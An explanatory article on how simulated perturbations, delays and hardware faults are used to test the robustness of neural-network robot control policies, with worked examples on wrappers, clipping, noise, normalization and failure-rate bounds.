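# Simulated perturbations and hardware faults in testing the robustness of control policies

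## What are disturbances, faults and failures in a control loop?

A control policy is the rule by which a robot turns sensor readings into motor commands. In current research the rule is often a neural network, and engineers usually train it in simulation, where falls damage nothing and thousands of copies of the robot can run at once. They also do much of their robustness testing there. A tester adds noise to the readings, delays the commands, pushes the simulated body or changes its weight, and records how well the robot still performs. Real robots also face noise, delays and pushes, but they can break too: sensors freeze, motors overheat, joints seize and cables work loose. How much a simulated test reveals about breakage depends partly on which part of the robot breaks and whether the simulator includes that part.

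### One control step on a real robot

ANYmal is a 32 kg four-legged research robot, about the size of a medium dog, with three motorised joints in each leg. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues ran their walking policy on it 200 times a second, so one control step lasted 5 milliseconds.

Suppose the robot has started to tip to the left. The tilt is a physical quantity, not yet reflected in the computer. A gyroscope in the inertial measurement unit (IMU), a small package of motion sensors, detects the rotation, while rotary encoders measure the angle of each joint. On ANYmal, software computes joint speed from successive angles because no sensor measures it directly, and this makes the speed estimate noisy.

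The readings then have to reach the computer. *Demonstrating Berkeley Humanoid Lite* (Chi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes a 3D-printed robot in which the motors of each limb share a CAN bus, a data line that carries a million bits a second. The computer exchanges messages with the motors and the IMU 250 times a second, ten times for every run of the policy. The quadruped in *MEVIUS* (2024) has all 12 motors on a single link, and its control cycle runs 150 times a second.

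The state estimator comes next. This program combines readings from several sensors to estimate quantities that none of them measures alone, such as the body's forward speed. ANYmal's estimator also calculates the body's height from the geometry of the legs, assuming the ground is flat. Some robots skip parts of this step. The policy of Chi and colleagues needs no added estimator, and the humanoid's software in *A Change of Frame Makes the Capture Point Proprioceptive* (2026) holds the body's position and linear velocity at zero in a calculation where both cancel out.

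The policy then receives an observation and returns an action. In *Towards bridging the gap* (Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter, 2025), the observation for a later ANYmal policy has 48 numbers: the body's velocity, its rate of rotation, the direction of gravity, the user's speed commands, 12 joint angles, 12 joint speeds and the previous action. The action is 12 target angles, one for each joint.

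A target angle moves nothing by itself. A proportional-derivative (PD) controller first converts it into a torque. With the settings of Hwangbo and colleagues, in radians and newton-metres, the rule is:

torque = 50 × (target angle − measured angle) − 0.1 × joint speed

A target 0.1 radians ahead of a joint at rest therefore calls for 5 Nm of torque. Another controller calculates the electric current that should produce this torque, and the motor driver converts the current into voltages for the motor's windings. The motor turns, the gearbox reduces the speed and increases the torque, and a spring between the gearbox and the joint deflects and applies torque to the joint. The leg then pushes against the ground, which may stop the body from tipping.

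### The same step in a simulator

A physics engine is a program that stores the state, a description of the robot and its surroundings at one instant, and calculates the state a moment later. Usually, the policy sends the engine an action and gets back an observation.

Reinforcement learning, the usual way to train such a policy, is a form of trial and error. Each attempt is an episode. In the walking experiments of Hwangbo and colleagues it lasted six simulated seconds, or less if the body hit the ground or a joint went past its limit. At every step the program computes a reward, a number that is higher when the robot does what the designers want, and the return is the sum of the rewards, usually with later ones counting for less. Training adjusts the network so as to raise the expected return. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of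 real-world reinforcement learning*, set this out as a Markov decision process, with a transition rule at its centre:

s(t+1) ~ P(s(t), a(t))

The next state s(t+1) is drawn from a probability distribution P that depends only on the current state s(t) and the action a(t). Anything left out of both the state and P therefore cannot affect what happens next. For example, a simulated robot's motors cannot overheat if the simulation has no variable for motor temperature.

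Quite a lot is left out. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe the ordinary training simulation as one with full visibility of the system and zero latency. In *Towards Low-Gravity Planetary Exploration using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the controller is identical in both worlds, yet NVIDIA's simulator Isaac Lab provides every state directly, while the physical robot needs a motion-capture system for its orientation and readings from the motors for its joints. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, catalogue many more such differences. Laid along the chain, a basic simulator looks roughly like this:

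| Link | On the robot | In a basic simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Encoders and IMU, with noise and drift | Exact values from the state, perhaps with simple noise |
| Data bus | Shared line with delays and lost packets | Absent: values arrive at once |
| State estimator | Infers speed and tilt | Absent: the engine already holds both |
| Policy | Neural network | The same network |
| Joint controller | Firmware, often with hidden filters and limits | One PD equation |
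| Motor driver and battery | Latency, current caps, sagging voltage | Absent |
| Motor | Friction, uneven magnetic pull, heat | Ideal source of torque |
| Gearbox | Play between the teeth, flexing, wear | Absent, or a constant added to the inertia |
| Motion | Flexible parts on irregular ground | Rigid bodies with simplified contact |

The motor row leaves out the most physical detail. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (Yamamori, Ishihara and colleagues, 2026) gives one equation for a simulated joint and another for a joint on the robot. In the simulator, the joint's inertia times its acceleration equals the PD torque plus any external torque. On the robot, the driving term is a current multiplied by a torque constant, and the equation subtracts a disturbance current, damping, speed-dependent friction and the external load from it.

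Newer simulators include some of this detail. *Isaac Lab* (2025) offers a PD actuator that delays each command by a set number of steps, a motor model whose torque limit depends on speed, and neural networks that imitate a measured actuator. It still does not simulate the electro-mechanical dynamics of a DC motor.

These omissions can make a policy fail on the real robot. Hwangbo and colleagues trained one policy with an ideal actuator model and another with a detailed analytical model tuned for more than a week. Neither policy could take a single step on the real ANYmal without falling. They succeeded when they trained a policy with a small neural network fitted to measurements from the robot's own joints. The network's torque predictions were off by 0.74 Nm on average, compared with 3.55 Nm for the ideal model. On the MEVIUS robot, a policy trained without the communication delay would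 shake the legs hard enough to break them, so the robot's builders trained with random delays of one to three frames.

None of those robots had a broken part. The researchers were dealing with the reality gap, the difference between a simulator and a healthy machine, and simple methods often narrowed it enough. Bjelonic and colleagues fitted 49 numbers to a 12-joint robot (inertia, damping, friction and an angle offset for each joint, plus one overall delay), and policies trained this way walked on three main platforms and ten further robots. A few constants can thus represent a whole chain of hardware, provided that the hardware keeps behaving as it did during the measurements. A fault changes that behavior. It may also occur in a part that the constants replaced, such as a connector or an estimator, and the simulator then can't reproduce the fault directly because it doesn't model that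 part separately.

### Four words from control engineering

Control engineers settled their vocabulary for disturbances, faults and failures decades ago. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), reproduces definitions that Rolf Isermann and P. Ballé published in 1997. *Terminology in fault detection and diagnosis* (Isermann, 2011) traces these definitions to a coordinated effort within IFAC's technical committee SAFEPROCESS.

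In this vocabulary, a disturbance is "an unknown (and uncontrolled) input acting on a system". Wind is the standard example, but a push from a passer-by also counts. In robustness testing, it helps to reserve the word for unwanted influences on a machine whose parts all work.

A fault is "an unpermitted deviation of at least one characteristic property or parameter" from the acceptable, usual or standard condition. Somebody has to decide which deviations are permitted. Chi and colleagues found up to 0.0229 radians (about 1.3 degrees) of play in six freshly printed gearboxes. During a 60-hour endurance test, the play in one gearbox grew but stayed within what they considered acceptable, so on their robot it counts as ordinary wear. The designer of a precision surgical arm might well scrap a gearbox with the same play.

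A failure is more severe than a fault. IFAC reserves the word for a "permanent interruption", after which the system can no longer do a job required of it, even in the conditions it was designed for. *Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes a fault as a state and a failure as an event. Between the two, the faulty system still does its job, but less well. Whether a problem counts as a fault or a failure also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. An encoder that has stopped sending readings has failed as an encoder, but this is a fault in the robot, which may still be able to walk.

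"Perturbation" is the term whose use has moved furthest from its definition. IFAC defines it as an input that causes a temporary departure from the current state, which would include a shove. People who test policies use the word for a deliberate change to the signals or physics of a simulation, which may last for the whole episode. Perturbations in this second sense are made by a tester, unlike disturbances and faults, which happen to machines. The second sense is the relevant one for robustness tests.

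Machine-learning papers often mix the four. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of more than sixty test tasks, uses "disruption" for sensor noise, hostile interference and altered physics. It puts "accidental malfunctions" in the same category as measurement noise and gives a quadruped with a malfunctioning leg as an example of a "disturbance". This does little harm there, because all of these enter the mathematics as a changed observation, action or transition rule. Control engineers sometimes mix terms too. Yamamori and colleagues combine the friction inside a motor and the load outside it into one "disturbance torque", which is sensible when a controller has to cancel both. The mixing becomes a problem when a reader takes a good score under random noise as evidence that a robot will cope with broken hardware.

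### Four cases

A gust of wind that hits a walking robot is a disturbance, because every part of the robot still works. A tester can imitate the gust with a perturbation, such as a sideways force on the simulated body. IFAC counts an interruption as a failure only if it is permanent, so a robot that falls over has not necessarily failed. Hwangbo and colleagues laid ANYmal on the ground in nine awkward positions, and it righted itself every time. For such a robot, a fall is closer to what IFAC calls a malfunction, an intermittent irregularity.

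For example, a gyroscope's data sheet might specify a maximum offset of 1 degree per second (an invented figure). At an offset of 0.8, the gyroscope is working properly. Its reading contains an error, meaning a deviation from the true value, but the designers have accepted errors of that size, and the offset is one more disturbance for the policy. If the offset grows to 1.2, the gyroscope is faulty.

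Little has changed for the policy, though. It receives a rotation rate that is wrong by 1.2 instead of 0.8, and a tester can produce either error by adding a constant to the observation. The data sheet sets the limit of 1.0 that separates a healthy sensor from a faulty one. Neither the policy nor the physics changes abruptly at that limit, and a policy might tolerate an offset of 3 or fail at 0.5.

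A motor that delivers 80% of its torque is harder to classify. It is faulty if it is specified to deliver more, but it has not failed as long as the robot can do its work. That may depend on the task, since walking on flat floors may take only a fraction of the torque needed to climb stairs. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that a drop in battery voltage lowers the maximum torque at the joint, so a healthy motor can show the same weakness as the battery runs down.

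"80%" is also ambiguous and could correspond to several different simulations. It could mean that every torque arrives at four-fifths of its intended size. Under the PD rule above, a joint holding a load of 10 Nm would then settle 0.25 radians from its target instead of 0.2. If only the maximum torque has dropped, the joint behaves normally until the robot needs more than the reduced maximum. ANYmal can also measure the torque at its joints, so its current controller could compensate for a shortfall, hiding the weakness until the motor reached its limit.

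### Robust to what?

A policy is robust if it keeps its performance under a stated set of changes. The tester has to choose the changes, a measure of performance and a tolerable loss. Let J(π, M) be the expected return of policy π in environment M, and let U be the set of changed environments. The policy is robust over U if J(π, M) stays above a chosen level for every M in U. A weaker definition requires only that the average of J(π, M) over U stay above that level, so a policy can meet it even if the robot always falls in a few environments.

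Calling a policy robust means little without specifying U. Hwangbo and colleagues call their policies robust to changes in hardware, and they list the changes: more than three months of heavy use, about 2 kg of extra equipment, and a new drive with a spring three times stiffer. Their results are good evidence of robustness to wear, added weight and changes in stiffness, but hardly any evidence of robustness to a knee losing all its torque.

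A simulated test counts as evidence about a fault only if some member of U matches the fault signature. This signature is the effect of the fault on the observations, on the actions that the machine actually executes and on its motion, over the whole time that the fault lasts. As the gyroscope example showed, a perturbation's label doesn't determine whether it matches. A constant added to a gyroscope reading may match a gyroscope fault very well. But if a cable loses contact only when the knee bends, the error depends on the robot's own movement, and constant or independent random noise does not reproduce that dependence.

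## How does a wrapper add a perturbation to a simulated environment?

A wrapper is a thin layer of code between a policy and a simulated environment. It can change an action before the environment receives it and an observation before the policy receives it, without modifying the policy or the simulator. This is enough for many robustness tests, but tests that change the simulated physics need code that accesses the simulator directly. With either method, the result can depend on easily overlooked details, such as whether the code enforces the action limits before or after it adds the perturbation.

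### Reset and step

Many test environments follow the interface of Gymnasium, an open-source Python library. The interface has two main calls, `reset` and `step`. `reset` starts an episode and returns the first observation and a dictionary of extra information. `step` takes an action, advances the simulation by one control step and returns the next observation, the reward, two flags that mark the end of an episode, and another dictionary of extra information. The first flag, `terminated`, means that the task has ended, for instance because the robot fell. The second, `truncated`, usually means that time ran out.

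The library's documentation, the Farama Foundation's *Wrappers*, gives examples on CartPole, a task in which a moving cart balances a pole. The observation has four numbers (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rate of rotation). With one random seed, a reset returns 0.027, −0.006, 0.036 and 0.020. One wrapper adds a random number between 0 and 0.1 to each of them, and the same reset then returns 0.082, 0.065, 0.096 and 0.074. The wrapper changes the policy's input but doesn't move the cart or the pole. Because the random numbers average 0.05 rather than zero, it adds a constant offset as well as noise.

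A wrapper that perturbs both signals could look like this in simplified code:

```
class PerturbedEnvironment:

    reset(seed):
        obs, info = inner.reset(seed)
        bias = draw_bias()                    # once per episode
        return obs + bias + draw_noise(), info

    step(action):
        executed = clip(action, -1, 1) + offset
        obs, reward, terminated, truncated, info = inner.step(executed)
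        seen = obs + bias + draw_noise()      # new noise at every step
        return seen, reward, terminated, truncated, info
```

Here `inner` is the original environment. The wrapper changes the action before the inner step and the observation after it, and returns the reward and the two flags unchanged. The wrapped environment has the same two calls as the original, so the policy runs on it without modification.

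For the same reason, `inner` can be a wrapped environment, which lets a tester combine perturbations. Actions pass through the wrappers from the outermost to the innermost, and observations pass back in the opposite order.

### Changes to the physics

To change a robot's mass, friction or gravity, the code has to overwrite values in the physics engine's model, because changing observations or actions doesn't alter them. To simulate a push, it has to pass the engine an external force to apply to one part of the body. Each engine stores these quantities differently, so *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library of training methods and robustness tests, uses a separate adapter for each new simulator. Its adapter for Isaac Lab covers changes to physics, actions and delays.

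Benchmarks usually offer both kinds of change through the same call. In Robust Gymnasium, the benchmark by Gu and colleagues, the user calls `step` with a dictionary containing the action and a set of robustness settings, and gets back the usual five values. The settings might add noise to the observation or alter gravity, but which ones are available depends on the task. The benchmark has at least 170 tasks, according to its documentation's *Overview*. In the examples that Gu and colleagues list, every family of tasks has perturbed observations, actions and rewards, but only the family of standard robots in the physics engine MuJoCo also has perturbed dynamics.

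One of their physics perturbations varies the gravity on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot:

gravity = 14.715 + 4.905 × sin(0.5 × i)

Gravity then swings between 9.81 and 19.62 m/s², or one to two times its value on Earth. The code calls the counter i `i_episode`, but the text describes it as the training step number, and these two definitions produce very different tests. If i counts episodes, gravity changes little or not at all within an episode and completes a cycle about every 12.6 episodes. If i counts steps, gravity completes about 80 cycles in an episode of 1,000 steps.

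Some perturbations can be made either in the simulator's model or in a wrapper. For a simple motor in MuJoCo, the gear is the number that converts a command into a torque, so a command of 0.5 with a gear of 100 gives 50 Nm. To imitate a weak motor, a tester can lower the gear to 80 or have a wrapper multiply every command by 0.8. Both changes reduce the torque to 40 Nm, but the scores can still differ because many MuJoCo tasks subtract a penalty for large commands. The environment calculates this penalty from a command of 0.5 in the first case and 0.4 in the second, so the wrapped robot loses fewer points for the same motion.

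### A formal scheme

Gu and colleagues call a function that alters one part of the exchange between policy and environment a disruptor. With disruptors, one control step runs as follows:

| Stage | Rule |
|---|---|
| The policy receives an altered state | s̃(t) = D_s(s(t)) |
| It chooses an action | a(t) ~ π(s̃(t)) |
| The environment receives an altered action | ã(t) = D_a(a(t)) |
| The state changes | s(t+1) ~ P(s(t), ã(t)) |
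| The learner receives an altered reward | r̃(t) = D_r(r(t)) |

The environment disruptor replaces the original transition rule and reward function with P and r. If none of the disruptors changes anything, the result is the ordinary decision process used in training.

A disruptor can work in four modes. Random disturbance draws noise from a Gaussian or a uniform distribution. Adversarial disturbance uses an algorithm to choose the disturbance, with the aim of lowering the policy's performance. Every disruptor can use these two modes, but the other two apply only to the environment. Internal dynamic shift changes the robot, for example by lengthening its torso from 0.3 to 0.5. External disturbance changes the robot's surroundings, for example by moving a table or adding a second arm that gets in the way.

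The timing is a separate choice. A disruptor can act at every step, once per episode, at fixed intervals or at random moments. It can act during both training and testing, or only during testing, in which case the policy has had no chance to learn about it beforehand.

Gu and colleagues use a large language model as one of their adversaries. Their example code prompts the model with the current observation, the current and previous rewards and an allowed range for the noise. It asks for a slightly revised observation and passes the answer to the policy. This code states the range only in the prompt and doesn't check whether the answer respects it. The wrapper would have to enforce the range itself to support a claim that a policy is robust to noise within that range.

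The formula for the altered state also can't represent a delayed reading unless the state includes a record of the past, because D_s depends only on the current state. For this reason, Chen and colleagues list latency as a separate source, although Gu and colleagues mention time delays among the reasons for imperfect observations.

### Seven fields and a list of operators

The library of Chen and colleagues describes each perturbation with seven fields:

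- **Source:** the place where the change enters, namely observation, action, dynamics, reward or cost, latency, or semantics (the look of the scene or the position of the goal).
- **Factor:** the quantity that changes, such as gravity or friction.
- **Mode:** the way the code constructs the change, for example by random draw, by adversarial search or by setting a fixed value.
- **Magnitude:** the distance from the normal value.
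- **Resampling rule:** how often the code draws a new value.
- **Schedule:** an optional rule for varying the magnitude within an episode.
- **Seed:** the number that makes the random draws repeatable.

For motors that are weak throughout an episode, the source is dynamics, the factor is the actuator gear, the mode is a fixed value and the magnitude is 0.8. No random draws or schedule are needed. For motors that weaken gradually, only the schedule has to change. This description is more precise than a label such as "actuator perturbation", and another laboratory could use it to repeat the test.

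The table lists the main operators and the settings that Chen and colleagues tested one at a time on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. One control step on Hopper lasts 8 milliseconds.

| Operator | What the code does | Settings on Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Adds a new random number to each value at every step | Standard deviation 0.10, among others |
| Held bias | Draws an offset and keeps it for the episode | None |
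| Delay buffer | Executes a command from an earlier step | 1 step |
| Interpolated delay | Estimates the observation at an earlier time | 2–4, 4–8 or 8–16 ms |
| Gear scaling | Multiplies the torque that each command produces | 0.8 for the whole episode |
| Ramp | Changes the strength of a perturbation gradually | Gear from 1.0 to 0.8 over 1,000 steps |
| Push | Applies a force to one part of the body for a short time | 60 N on the torso, for 12 steps in every 250 |
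| Bounded adversarial change | Searches for a small change that alters the policy's output | Limit of 0.02 or 0.05 |

Unfortunately, the Hopper settings do not include a held bias, the operator that best matches the drifting gyroscope in the previous section. The library offers this operator, but the tests of single perturbations on observations use only noise and adversarial changes.

A delay buffer stores recent commands and executes one from a fixed number of steps ago. An episode starts with no earlier command to execute, so Chen and colleagues fill the gap with the first command. With a delay of one step, the robot executes its first command twice and then stays one step behind.

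The buffer can only delay by whole steps, so with 8-millisecond steps it would round a 2-millisecond delay down to zero. The interpolated delay avoids this by estimating the observation between two stored ones. Suppose a joint angle was 0.20 radians at the previous step and is 0.24 now. With a delay of 2 milliseconds, the wrapper returns 0.23. This imitates a short, steady lag well, but it is less like a lost data packet, after which a robot's computer might keep using the old value of 0.20.

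How far the ramp weakens the motors depends on how long the robot stays up. The gear reaches 0.8 only at step 1,000, which is also the maximum length of a Hopper episode. A robot that falls at step 200 has never had a gear below 0.96, so its low score is weak evidence of how it would have walked with motors at 80%.

Every two seconds, the wrapper pushes the robot in a random direction for just under a tenth of a second. Unlike gear scaling, a push doesn't change the robot itself, so the policy only has to recover from it.

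The adversarial operator looks at the policy's network. It searches for an altered observation o′ in which no value differs from the true observation o by more than a limit ε, and which changes the policy's output as much as possible:

choose o′ to maximise the difference between π(o′) and π(o), with |o′ᵢ − oᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

The adversarial search follows the gradient of the network's output, so it needs a differentiable network without memory. It looks for the largest change in the action, which isn't necessarily the change that makes the robot fall. Other operators in the same family change the action directly, for example by subtracting a bounded amount in the direction of the command the policy has just chosen.

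The operator table has no entry that drops a reading or freezes a signal at its last value, although the accompanying text mentions "missing or imperfect feedback" as something a perturbed observation can represent. The older test suite of Dulac-Arnold and colleagues includes both dropped and stuck signals. The table also has no entry for a locked joint and no separate entry for a limp one, and the published Hopper settings name no individual joint.

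A user could build some of these faults from the existing parts. One operator assigns a value to a named parameter of the model, so setting the gear of one motor to zero would remove its torque. Freezing a sensor is harder because it would need a delay that applies only to that sensor and grows by one step at every time step. Adding a constant to the reading does not work, because the error of a frozen sensor changes whenever the true value does.

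### Clipping

Simulated robots usually have limits on their actions, and a wrapper can clip values that exceed them, meaning it replaces each one with the nearest limit. In an example from the Farama Foundation, the limits for Hopper are ±1, so a wrapper that receives the action (5, −2, 0) executes (1, −1, 0).

Suppose the policy returns 1.3 for one joint, and a tester wants to subtract 0.2 from the command. Without the perturbation, the robot executes 1.0.

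| Order | Calculation | Executed action |
|---|---|---|
| Clip first | 1.3 → 1.0, then 1.0 − 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Clip last | 1.3 − 0.2 = 1.1, then 1.1 → 1.0 | 1.0 |

If clipping comes last, the perturbation has no effect, but the log still records an offset of −0.2, and the policy appears perfectly robust to it.

Whether a perturbation should come before or after clipping depends on what the test simulates. An offset that arises in software, before the motor driver applies its limits, should be added before clipping. A weak motor should be simulated after clipping, because no command can restore the missing torque. Chen and colleagues clip first in most of their action tests, but they also include an opposing change of 0.20 that they apply before clipping and label as such.

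The choice can also distort comparisons between training methods. In common implementations, policies trained with the PPO algorithm can return values outside the limits, while those trained with SAC can't. If a small offset is added before clipping, it doesn't change the applied action of a PPO policy that habitually returns 1.3, but it does change that of a SAC policy that returns 0.99. The PPO policy might then score better simply because its outputs are larger.

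Clipping first doesn't entirely remove the problem, because the physics engine may have its own limits. If a wrapper clips a command to 1.0 and then adds noise of +0.1, MuJoCo can cut the resulting 1.1 back to 1.0, but noise of −0.1 still lowers the command to 0.9. A joint at full power therefore loses the positive half of the noise. With a standard deviation of 0.1, this lowers its average command by about 0.04, so noise that was meant to be symmetric acts partly like a weaker motor.

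### The order of noise and delay

On a real robot, noise usually arises in the sensor and the delay comes afterwards, on the data bus. A wrapper can apply noise and delay in either order. The order makes no statistical difference if the delay is a fixed number of whole steps and the noise is independent, because either way every observation is an old value plus one random number.

The order of noise and delay matters when the delay interpolates between stored readings. If the wrapper adds the noise first, interpolation averages the errors in two readings, which partly cancel. Halfway between the readings, noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 shrinks to about 0.07. Successive observations also share some of their noise, because each stored reading contributes to more than one of them. If the wrapper adds the noise after the delay, the noise keeps its full size and each error is independent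 of the last.

The order of the noise and the delay also matters if the delay varies from step to step, since the wrapper may then return the same old reading twice. If the noise is added before the delay, the two observations are identical, as they would be if a packet arrived late. If it is added after the delay, they differ slightly, so the old reading looks new. A program that detects old data by looking for repeated values would therefore work only in the first case.

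Chen and colleagues describe a combination of perturbations as an ordered list. Each perturbation has its own stream of random numbers. If the noise and the delay shared one stream, adding the delay would change all the later noise values, which would make it harder to tell how much of a change in the score came from the delay.

A delay wrapper has to return something before the first delayed observation is available. The Farama Foundation's wrapper returns zeros until it has stored enough observations, so a two-step delay on CartPole begins with two observations of zero. In CartPole, zeros describe the ideal state, a motionless cart at the centre of the track with a perfectly upright pole. Chen and colleagues return the observation from the reset instead. The choice hardly matters over a long episode, but a robot that starts off balance could fall during the first few steps.

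### Units

Observations mix quantities with very different ranges. Noise of 0.10 on a joint angle in radians is an error of nearly 6 degrees, which is large for a leg joint. The same 0.10 on a joint speed of several radians per second may be negligible. Using one noise level for the whole observation therefore tests some sensors much more severely than others.

Many training programs first normalize the observation by subtracting each value's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If the wrapper adds noise after this step, 0.10 means a tenth of each value's standard deviation. If it adds the noise before, 0.10 is in the value's own unit, such as radians or metres. Chen and colleagues offer both versions, as plain Gaussian noise and as relative noise that scales with each value's standard deviation. If two quantities had standard deviations of 0.05 and 5, for example, plain noise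 of 0.10 would be 200% of the first standard deviation and 2% of the second, while relative noise of 0.10 would be 10% of each.

Neither version takes its noise levels from a data sheet, which would give each sensor its own error in physical units. Relative noise affects the parts of the observation more evenly, but its size depends on how much the robot moved while the spread of the readings was measured.

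Normalization can undo a perturbation. The Farama Foundation's normalizing wrapper subtracts a running average of the observations, which it updates by default with each new observation. If a tester adds a constant bias before a newly created normalizer, the average soon includes the bias, and the wrapper subtracts it. The policy then receives almost the same values as in a test without bias. If the average already covers a million training steps, an episode of 1,000 steps would remove only about 0.1% of the bias. The wrapper has a setting that stops the updates, and it is safest to use it during tests.

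The tester must also decide which values to perturb. *OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which simulated hands play the piano, adds noise to the measured positions of the hands and keys but not to the notes that the policy is supposed to play. For the walking robot ANYmal, 15 of the 48 numbers in the observation used by Bjelonic and colleagues are the user's speed commands and the policy's previous action. These come from the computer, not from sensors, so adding noise to all 48 would simulate more than sensor error.

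### Redrawing per step or per episode

Two perturbations with the same distribution can be very different tests, depending on how often the wrapper draws a new value. If it draws a random error with a standard deviation of 0.10 at every step, the average error over 100 steps is typically about 0.01, and the robot's inertia smooths out much of the errors' effect. If it draws one error at the reset and holds it, the average is typically about 0.10. A walking robot with a held error in its measured tilt may lean to one side for the whole episode.

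Redrawing a physical quantity at every step can also produce an unrealistic world, since a robot's mass, for example, doesn't change 100 times a second. Chen and colleagues draw physical parameters at the reset, whereas Xu and colleagues offer the option to redraw gravity and friction at every episode or at every step. Redrawing at every step may still be useful as a stress test, but it isn't necessarily harder than redrawing at every episode, because rapid variations around the normal value can cancel out.

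The shape of the distribution also matters. If a tester draws a multiplier for the mass uniformly between 0.5 and 2, two thirds of the robots are heavier than normal. The tester can instead draw the logarithm of the multiplier uniformly, which makes halving and doubling equally likely.

### True and perturbed rewards

In the pseudocode above, the wrapper passes on the reward that the inner environment calculated from the true state, which is usually what a tester wants. Suppose a robot earns one point per metre per second of forward speed. It is moving at 1.0 m/s, but a biased estimate puts its speed at 1.5 m/s. If the wrapper recalculated the reward from the altered observation, the robot would earn 1.5 points instead of 1.0, and a larger overestimate would raise its score further.

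Gu and colleagues avoid this in their formal objective, which adds up the rewards for the true state and the executed action, r(s(t), ã(t)), even when the learner receives an altered reward during training. Xu and colleagues otherwise follow the same scheme, but their objective adds up the altered rewards r̃(t). This makes little difference if the alteration is noise with an average of zero, but their settings include constant shifts of up to 0.5 per step. Over the 597 steps of *Clair de Lune*, a shift of 0.5 would change the undiscounted total by almost 300 points even if the keystrokes stayed the same.

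Perturbing the reward doesn't test the robustness of a policy that has finished training. The reward is not part of the policy's observation, so changing it affects the score but not the policy's actions. Chen and colleagues therefore alter rewards only during training and then test the resulting policies on the normal task.

The flag that ends an episode raises the same issue. In a simulator, it normally depends on the true state, so the episode ends when the robot has fallen. A physical robot must use its own sensors to decide when to shut down, and a faulty sensor could make it shut down while walking normally or keep its motors running after a fall. A wrapper that changes only the observation leaves that decision out of the test.

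## What do simulated perturbations make easy to test, and what have they shown?

In a simulator, a tester can change one quantity by an exact amount, replay the same random events for every policy, and let the robot fall thousands of times. No laboratory can do all of this with a physical robot. These tests have shown that policies often lose performance quickly as perturbations grow, and that robustness training helps only modestly. The most damaging perturbation differs from task to task, so results from a hopping robot are a poor guide to how a robot arm will perform.

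### Control over the conditions

A simulator lets an engineer change one factor and leave everything else alone. For example, bolting a weight to a real walking robot to test how it copes with extra mass may also shift its centre of mass and make its motors run hotter. In a simulator, the engineer can raise the mass alone. In the main experiment by Chen and colleagues with their library RobustRLlib, each of the 220 conditions changes a single factor, such as gravity, friction or motor strength, so a drop in a policy's score must come from that factor or from chance.

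Testers can also raise the severity in steps, which shows whether a policy's performance falls gradually or suddenly. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the mildest of four levels sets gravity to 0.9 or 1.1 times normal, and the most severe sets it to 0.6 or 1.4 times. However, the levels are not comparable across tasks. The first level for motor strength is 0.9 or 1.1 times normal on Hopper but 0.4 times normal on a robot arm, and in one maze task the fourth level leaves the motors with 5% of their strength. An average over all tasks at one level therefore mixes mild changes with drastic ones.

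Every policy can face the same random events, too. Chen and colleagues run 20 paired episodes per condition, using the same random seed for each policy. This makes comparisons more precise because good and bad luck affect all the policies alike. If the scores of two policies have the same standard deviation σ and a correlation ρ, the difference between them has this standard deviation:

σ × √(2(1 − ρ))

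In an invented example with σ = 10 and no correlation, the average difference over 20 episodes is uncertain by about 3.2 points. A correlation of 0.8 reduces the uncertainty to 1.4 points, which would take 100 episodes to reach without pairing. Pairing helps less when two policies move very differently, because the same push then hits the robots in different postures.

Simulation also makes it easy to test combined perturbations. A tester can apply friction changes, pushes and delays together, then apply each one separately to see how much it degrades the policy's performance. On a real robot, these usually occur together, and it is hard to remove just one.

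A simulated robot that falls only needs to be reset, so a tester can push a policy past its limit, which is the surest way to find that limit. Doing this with a physical robot would mean dropping it repeatedly. In an early comparison of four training algorithms, *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) chose disturbance levels up to the point where every algorithm failed.

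Finally, simulation makes it easy to run many episodes. Chen and colleagues' main experiment covers 20 algorithms, of which eight learn online, by acting in the simulator, and twelve learn offline, from a fixed set of recorded data. The experiment tests each algorithm under 110 conditions, with five separately trained policies and 20 episodes per policy, for a total of 220,000 episodes. If each episode lasted eight seconds, the length of a full Hopper episode, a real robot would need about 20 days of uninterrupted running, not counting the time to pick it up.

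### How rare a failure can a test rule out?

Suppose a policy completes n independent episodes without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the failure rate were above this bound, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials would be less than 5%. For large n, the bound is about 3/n.

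| Episodes without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

Twenty clean runs are therefore weak evidence. A robot that falls in one run out of eight still has about a 7% chance of getting through all 20 without a fall. A single failure in 20 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 22%. To show that a policy fails less than once in a thousand runs, a tester needs 2,995 clean runs, which take little time in a simulator but would take a very long time on a robot.

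The bound from 10,000 simulated episodes holds only for conditions drawn the same way as the simulated ones. Suppose a connector comes loose in 1% of real runs and always makes the robot fall, but the simulator doesn't model connectors. The real failure rate is then at least 1%, more than thirty times the bound of 0.03%, and another million simulated episodes would not reveal the fault. Twenty runs on the real robot could reveal it, but they would have only an 18% chance of including even one loose connector.

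The formula also assumes that the episodes are independent. Glossop and colleagues evaluated each policy over 25 episodes, all from the same initial state. They always started a sudden, lasting disturbance two steps into the episode, so if neither the policy nor the simulator added any randomness, the 25 episodes in each of those tests were identical.

A similar problem arises when the claim is about a training method. Training is random, so one run may produce a good policy and the next a bad one. Testing five policies for 20 episodes each gives 100 episodes, but only five samples of what the method produces. If all five policies turn out well, then by the same formula, up to 45% of the method's policies could still be bad. Chen and colleagues therefore compute their uncertainty intervals by resampling whole training runs.

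### Which perturbations hurt most?

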